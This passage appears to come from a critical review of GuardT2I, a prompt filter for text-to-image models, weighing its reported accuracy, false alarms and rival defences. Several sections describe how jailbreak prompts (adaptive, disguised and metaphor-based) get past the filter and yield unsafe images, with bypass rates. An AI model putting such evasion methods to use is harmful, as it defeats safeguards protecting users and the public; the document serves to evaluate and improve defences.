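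Yang and colleagues also write that GuardT2I's false-positive rate is 18.39%, "89.23% lower" than the best competitor's. Both numbers come from the paper's first version, which had only four sets. OpenAI-Moderation averaged 34.80% on those sets, which is 89% higher than GuardT2I's rate. The usual calculation, which divides the difference by the competitor's rate, makes GuardT2I's rate 47% lower on those four sets and 30% lower on all six.

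There are smaller slips in the results table:

- OpenAI-Moderation's average AUROC appears as 91.51%, but its six scores average 90.51%.
- GuardT2I's false-positive rates for SneakyPrompt and MMA-Diffusion may have changed places. Six prompts out of 91 is 6.59%, the figure given for MMA-Diffusion, while 6.50% fits a set of 1,000.
- The AUROCs of Detoxify and NSFW-text-classifier also seem to have changed places on the four original sets. On MMA-Diffusion, Detoxify catches 95% of adversarial prompts at a 13.70% false-positive rate, which implies an AUROC of at least 82%. The table gives 79.27%, and 97.78% for NSFW-text-classifier.

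A more important problem is that two of GuardT2I's reported results on P4D appear to conflict. If GuardT2I catches 95% of attacks only when it blocks 41.67% of ordinary prompts, it must miss more than 5% of attacks at every lower false-positive rate. That takes at least 2.1 points (5% of 41.67%) off the AUROC, leaving at most 97.9%, but the reported AUROC is 98.36%. Unless a large number of prompts had exactly the same score, one of the two figures is wrong. A mistake in the AUROC would hardly matter, but if the 41.67% is wrong, GuardT2I's worst result may be better than it looks.

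### False alarms on a real service

Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 1%, or 10,000, are adversarial. A filter that catches 95% of them stops 9,500 attacks. The number of ordinary prompts it blocks depends on its false-positive rate:

| GuardT2I's FPR@TPR95 | Ordinary prompts blocked | Share of blocked prompts that are adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35% (Ring-A-Bell) | 3,465 | 73% |
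| 6.5% (SneakyPrompt) | 64,350 | 13% |
| 19.26% (average) | 190,674 | 5% |
| 41.67% (P4D) | 412,533 | 2% |

At the SneakyPrompt rate, GuardT2I would block nearly seven ordinary prompts for every attack it stopped. The false-positive rate would have to be below 1% for at least half of the blocked prompts to be adversarial.

Each row also uses a different threshold, set to catch 95% of one kind of adversarial prompt. An operator has to choose a single threshold without knowing which kind will arrive. To catch 95% of every kind in these tests, they would need the strictest of the six thresholds, which has a false-positive rate of about 42%, or about 35% if the P4D figure is wrong.

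Most operators would probably accept a lower catch rate instead. At a 5% false-positive rate, GuardT2I would block 49,500 ordinary prompts. It would stop about 9,000 of the 10,000 attacks if they were all like SneakyPrompt's, or about 7,400 if they were like the I2P-Sexual prompts.

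## Where GuardT2I fails

All the adversarial prompts in these tests come from projects older than GuardT2I, so nobody wrote them to get past this filter. A real attacker could read the paper and download the filter before writing prompts.

### Attackers who know the filter

Yang and colleagues argue that this knowledge doesn't help an attacker much, because evading the filter conflicts with keeping the image unsafe. An unsafe image needs an unsafe embedding, which a good translation describes in plain words. To pass the Sentence Similarity Checker, the typed prompt has to resemble this translation, so the attacker must give up the disguise. The translation must also avoid every word on the Verbalizer's list. The easiest way to pass both checks is to write a prompt with a harmless meaning, which produces a harmless image.

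GuardT2I can miss an unsafe prompt if the c·LLM mistranslates its embedding into innocent text, or if the translation expresses the unsafe content in words that the word list leaves out.

Yang and colleagues ran an adaptive attack on 100 prompts from MMA-Diffusion, assuming an attacker with complete knowledge of both the image generator and GuardT2I. They tried six settings, each with more emphasis on evading GuardT2I than the last. An attack counted as successful if the prompt got past GuardT2I and produced an NSFW image.

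| Emphasis on evasion | Bypass rate | Share of passed prompts that gave an NSFW image | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 33% | 36.00% | 12% |
| 2 | 47% | 25.50% | 12% |
| 3 | 51% | 25.50% | 13% |
| 4 | 62% | 25.81% | 16% |
| 5 | 70% | 18.75% | 13% |
| 6 (highest) | 71% | 12.67% | 9% |

The results fit the argument. As more prompts get past the filter, fewer of them produce an unsafe image, and the overall success rate never exceeds 16%. Knowing the defence also doesn't seem to have helped the attacker much. GuardT2I let through 10.2% of MMA-Diffusion's original prompts at a 5% false-positive rate, and the difference between that and 16% could be chance, since the adaptive test used only 100 prompts.

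But the best success rate rose from 16% to 24% when Yang and colleagues doubled the attack's effort, to about 30 minutes of computing per prompt. They don't report a longer run. At 24%, an attacker would need about four prompts, or two hours of computing, for each unsafe image.

The success rate also depends on how the images are judged. Yang and colleagues counted an image as NSFW if it triggered Stable Diffusion's own Safety Checker, which misses many unsafe images. When Qi and colleagues tested the same checker as a filter, it passed the images from 53% of MMA-Diffusion prompts, though some of those images may have been harmless. Any unsafe image that the checker missed in the adaptive test counted as a failed attack, so the true success rate could be higher, up to the bypass rate if every prompt that got past GuardT2I produced an unsafe image. Yang and colleagues add that the successful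 attacks tended to produce low-quality images, but they support this with examples rather than a measurement.

All six settings are versions of one attack, MMA-Diffusion, so the test is weak evidence of how GuardT2I would handle an attacker who knows the filter and writes fluent prompts. Yang and colleagues suggest that worried operators set a stricter threshold or run a second moderator alongside GuardT2I. The second moderator seems the better option, because a stricter threshold means refusing more ordinary users, while a second moderator would force an attacker to fool two filters with different weaknesses.

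### Harmful prompts that mean what they say

The similarity score measures only how closely a prompt matches the c·LLM's interpretation of it. If the c·LLM accurately reproduces a harmful request, the prompt passes unless the interpretation contains a word on the blocklist.

Yang and colleagues give two examples of this, both from I2P, and two of the opposite mistake. The table also includes the harmless porch prompt described earlier.

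| Prompt | Class | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Cover of a book on criminological theory | Ordinary | 0.63 |
| Image containing the word "Malayalam" and another rare word | Ordinary | 0.69 |
| News photo of Donald Trump in jail | Harmful | 0.74 |
| View from a porch | Ordinary | 0.90 |
| The film villain Thanos in the video game Grand Theft Auto | Harmful | 0.92 |

GuardT2I blocked the prompt at 0.69 and passed the one at 0.74, so its threshold for these examples must have been somewhere between the two. No other threshold would sort them correctly. One high enough to block the fake news photo would still block both prompts with rare words, and one low enough to pass those two would let the photo through. Blocking the Thanos prompt would take a threshold above 0.92, which would also refuse the view from the porch. (It's debatable whether the Thanos picture is harmful at all.)

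A more accurate c·LLM would fix the false alarms on the two ordinary prompts but would still miss the Trump prompt. The ordinary prompts scored low because the c·LLM garbled their rare words, so better translation would raise their scores. It would also raise the score of the Trump prompt, which passed because its translation was already close to the original.

Yang and colleagues consider the false alarms less serious because image generators struggle to depict rare terms anyway. This is reasonable for Stable Diffusion 1.5 but less convincing for newer generators that draw text well. A term that is rare in the training captions may also be common among a service's users. Malayalam, for instance, has tens of millions of speakers.

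To block harmful prompts such as one for a fake news photo of Donald Trump in jail, GuardT2I proposes adding words such as "Donald Trump" to the Verbalizer's list. This would stop the fake photo, but also every other picture of Trump, including cartoons and ordinary portraits. The harm comes from combining a real person, a jail and the style of a news photo, not from the name alone. An operator would also need to list every public figure someone might want to fake, and would probably learn of many omissions only after a fake had appeared. The c·LLM may also garble less famous names, as it did the rare words, and the Verbalizer can't match a misspelled name.

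The paper also proposes active learning, which means retraining GuardT2I on its failures. It's unclear what the c·LLM would learn from the Trump prompt, since its translation was essentially correct.

GuardT2I's original tests include no set of openly harmful prompts, but *AEIOU* tests it on three. GuardT2I caught 86% of 500 prompts from the message board 4chan, mostly insults and discriminatory statements, 79% of a set of mainly sexual captions from LAION-COCO, and 81% of NSFW200, a set of plainly worded sexual and bloody prompts. Microsoft's text moderator caught more on all three sets (99%, 83% and 83%) and raised far fewer false alarms. GuardT2I caught a slightly higher share of SneakyPrompt's disguised prompts (88%) than of the plain ones in NSFW200, as one would expect from a filter designed to detect disguised prompts.

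GuardT2I has even more trouble with figurative language. In *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that 91% of metaphor-based prompts passed GuardT2I and 82% also produced an unsafe image.

### Ordinary prompts refused

The most damaging result for GuardT2I is that it refuses many harmless prompts. Qi and colleagues retested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 for their paper on SafeGuider, a rival defence. It wrongly refused 72.83% of prompts from Conceptual Captions, a collection of image descriptions from web pages, and 47.66% of captions from MS COCO. The moderators from OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon refused at most 4% of either set, but let through 82% to 91% of sexual I2P prompts.

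Qi and colleagues treat each refusal as a black image when measuring image quality. GuardT2I therefore had a CLIP-Score of 21.55 on Conceptual Captions, compared with 27.52 for Stable Diffusion without a filter.

*AEIOU* contains a second independent retest. The table compares both retests with the original results at the 5% operating point. A dash means the team didn't report a comparable figure.

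| | Yang and colleagues | *AEIOU* | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adversarial prompts let through** | | | |
| SneakyPrompt | 9.89% | 11.65% | 6.50% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 10.20% | 16.35% | 17.70% |
| P4D | 8.75% | 14.33% | 11.01% |
| Ring-A-Bell, sexual | – | – | 0.82% |
| I2P, sexual | 26.4% | – | 25.46% |
| I2P, other themes | – | – | 33.68% |
| **Ordinary prompts refused** | | | |
| LAION-COCO captions | 5% | – | – |
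| MS COCO captions | – | 7.79% | 47.66% |
| Conceptual Captions | – | – | 72.83% |

The three teams roughly agree about the attacks. Their results for ordinary prompts are very different.

Qi and colleagues don't state the threshold they used, but it was probably similar to the original 5% setting. A stricter threshold would explain the extra refusals, but it would also have stopped more attacks. In the original tests, GuardT2I caught 95% of sexual I2P prompts when it refused 25.5% of ordinary ones. In the retest, it refused far more ordinary prompts and still let a quarter of the sexual I2P prompts through, about the same share as at the original 5% setting. The ordinary prompts must therefore have scored much lower in the retest.

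Caption style could explain some of that. The c·LLM was trained on LAION-COCO captions, which imitate the style of MS COCO. Conceptual Captions are based on alt text, the descriptions that website owners attach to their images, so they differ more from the training data. This would explain why GuardT2I did worse on them than on MS COCO. It doesn't explain why GuardT2I refused nearly half of the MS COCO captions, which should have been almost as easy as its training data.

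The *AEIOU* retest also used MS COCO captions, and GuardT2I refused only 7.79% of them. That test left out captions with sensitive words, but such words are too uncommon in descriptions of everyday photographs to explain a 40-point gap. It also used a threshold chosen to balance missed attacks against false alarms, where GuardT2I caught only 71% of all harmful prompts. Even so, GuardT2I's results on the attack sets were close to those in the SafeGuider retest.

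The most likely explanation for the MS COCO result is therefore a difference in setup, though it's unclear what the difference was. It wasn't the text encoder, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 use the same one. Both retests come from teams with a competing filter, who had little reason to get the best out of GuardT2I. That makes the lower figure more believable, since a competitor gains nothing by making GuardT2I look good.

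For short, plain captions, a false-positive rate of 5% to 8% therefore seems more realistic than 48%. The 73% rate for Conceptual Captions is harder to dismiss because no other team has tested GuardT2I on that set. Real users' prompts may be even less like the training captions.

### Filters that skip the translation

Several later defences also use the image generator's internal representation of a prompt, but they classify it directly instead of translating it back into text. A rare word or an unusual style therefore doesn't cause a false alarm merely because it is hard to translate.

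SafeGuider uses only the 768 numbers for the end marker. Qi and colleagues trained a small three-layer network on these numbers, using about 80% of a set of 9,275 ordinary and 10,585 adversarial prompts. The network gives each prompt a safety score from 0 to 1. It let through at most 5.48% of the prompts in any attack set and wrongly flagged 0.15% of MS COCO captions. It also flagged 0.70% of Conceptual Captions, but its ordinary training prompts came from that dataset, so the comparison with GuardT2I there is uneven.

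When SafeGuider flags a prompt, it searches for words to remove so that the embedding scores as safe but stays close to the original. It then generates an image from the remaining words instead of refusing, so ordinary prompts flagged by mistake can still produce images. The images aren't always safe. On sexual I2P prompts, SafeGuider removed 83% of the explicit content.

The AEIOU method looks further inside the text encoder, at its attention heads. These are small units that each gather a different kind of information from the prompt, and Stable Diffusion 1.4's encoder has 144 of them. For each head, the method finds the direction that best separates harmful from ordinary prompts. It then measures how far a new prompt points in that direction and averages the results:

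score(p) = (1/N) Σₕ ⟨cₕ, uₕ⟩ / ‖uₕ‖

Here cₕ is the output of head h for the prompt p, uₕ is the harmful direction for that head, and N is the number of heads. A higher score means a more suspicious prompt. In *AEIOU*'s own tests, this method caught 98% of harmful prompts with a false-positive rate of 0.85%. It took 0.64 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 352 for GuardT2I. Yang and colleagues measured about a sixth of that time for GuardT2I on the same type of GPU.

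*AEIOU* justifies using attention heads by arguing that the final embedding mixes harmful and harmless meanings too thoroughly to separate them well. SafeGuider's results cast doubt on this, because its classifier uses the final embedding and makes few mistakes. Part of *AEIOU*'s evidence is a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, but groups that overlap on such a map can still be easy to separate using all 768 numbers in each embedding.

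Both teams also tested adaptive attacks. The best attack on SafeGuider succeeded 1.84% of the time. Against AEIOU, an attack based on MMA-Diffusion succeeded on 28 of 100 prompts according to human judges, and on 6 after the team added 25 successful attacks to the training data. The prompts and judges differ from those in GuardT2I's test, so the results can't be used to rank the three filters. But the AEIOU result shows that a classifier can learn from a few failures, whereas GuardT2I's operators can only add words, change the threshold or retrain the translator.

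Alibaba's *InGuard*, published in September 2026, applies the approach to five current image generators. A small network grades each prompt for pornography, gore and protected cartoon characters. The system blocks the worst prompts, adjusts the embeddings of milder ones, and checks the picture about halfway through generation. The last step could catch an unsafe picture from an innocent prompt, which no prompt filter, including GuardT2I, can do reliably. In Alibaba's tests, which didn't include GuardT2I, InGuard blocked or noticeably changed 2.6% to 4.5% of harmless requests, compared with 9.3% to 10.6% for a conventional pair of text and image filters.

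Their results also suggest that some of the attacks GuardT2I handles best are becoming less important. MMA-Diffusion's prompts produced pornographic images between 1% and 26% of the time on the five newer generators, while Ring-A-Bell's still worked 45% to 60% of the time.

Unlike GuardT2I, all three alternatives need labelled examples of harmful prompts, so they may miss kinds of harm those examples don't include. InGuard, for example, doesn't cover hate or privacy, so it isn't designed to catch a fake photo of a politician in jail.

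The other defenses also explain less in words than GuardT2I does. SafeGuider gives a score, and InGuard gives a category and a grade. AEIOU highlights the words in the typed prompt that contributed most to its decision. In a test of 100 prompts, removing the highlighted words cut the number that produced NSFW images from 87 to 5, so the highlights identify what matters to the generator. But when the prompt is a string of gibberish, a moderator learns much less from a few highlighted fragments than from a sentence describing the likely picture.

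GuardT2I can provide that sentence, but the sentence doesn't always explain the refusal. A moderator can see the reason when the Verbalizer finds a listed word, but if the similarity check blocks a prompt for a book cover, the record shows only a garbled title and a score of 0.63.
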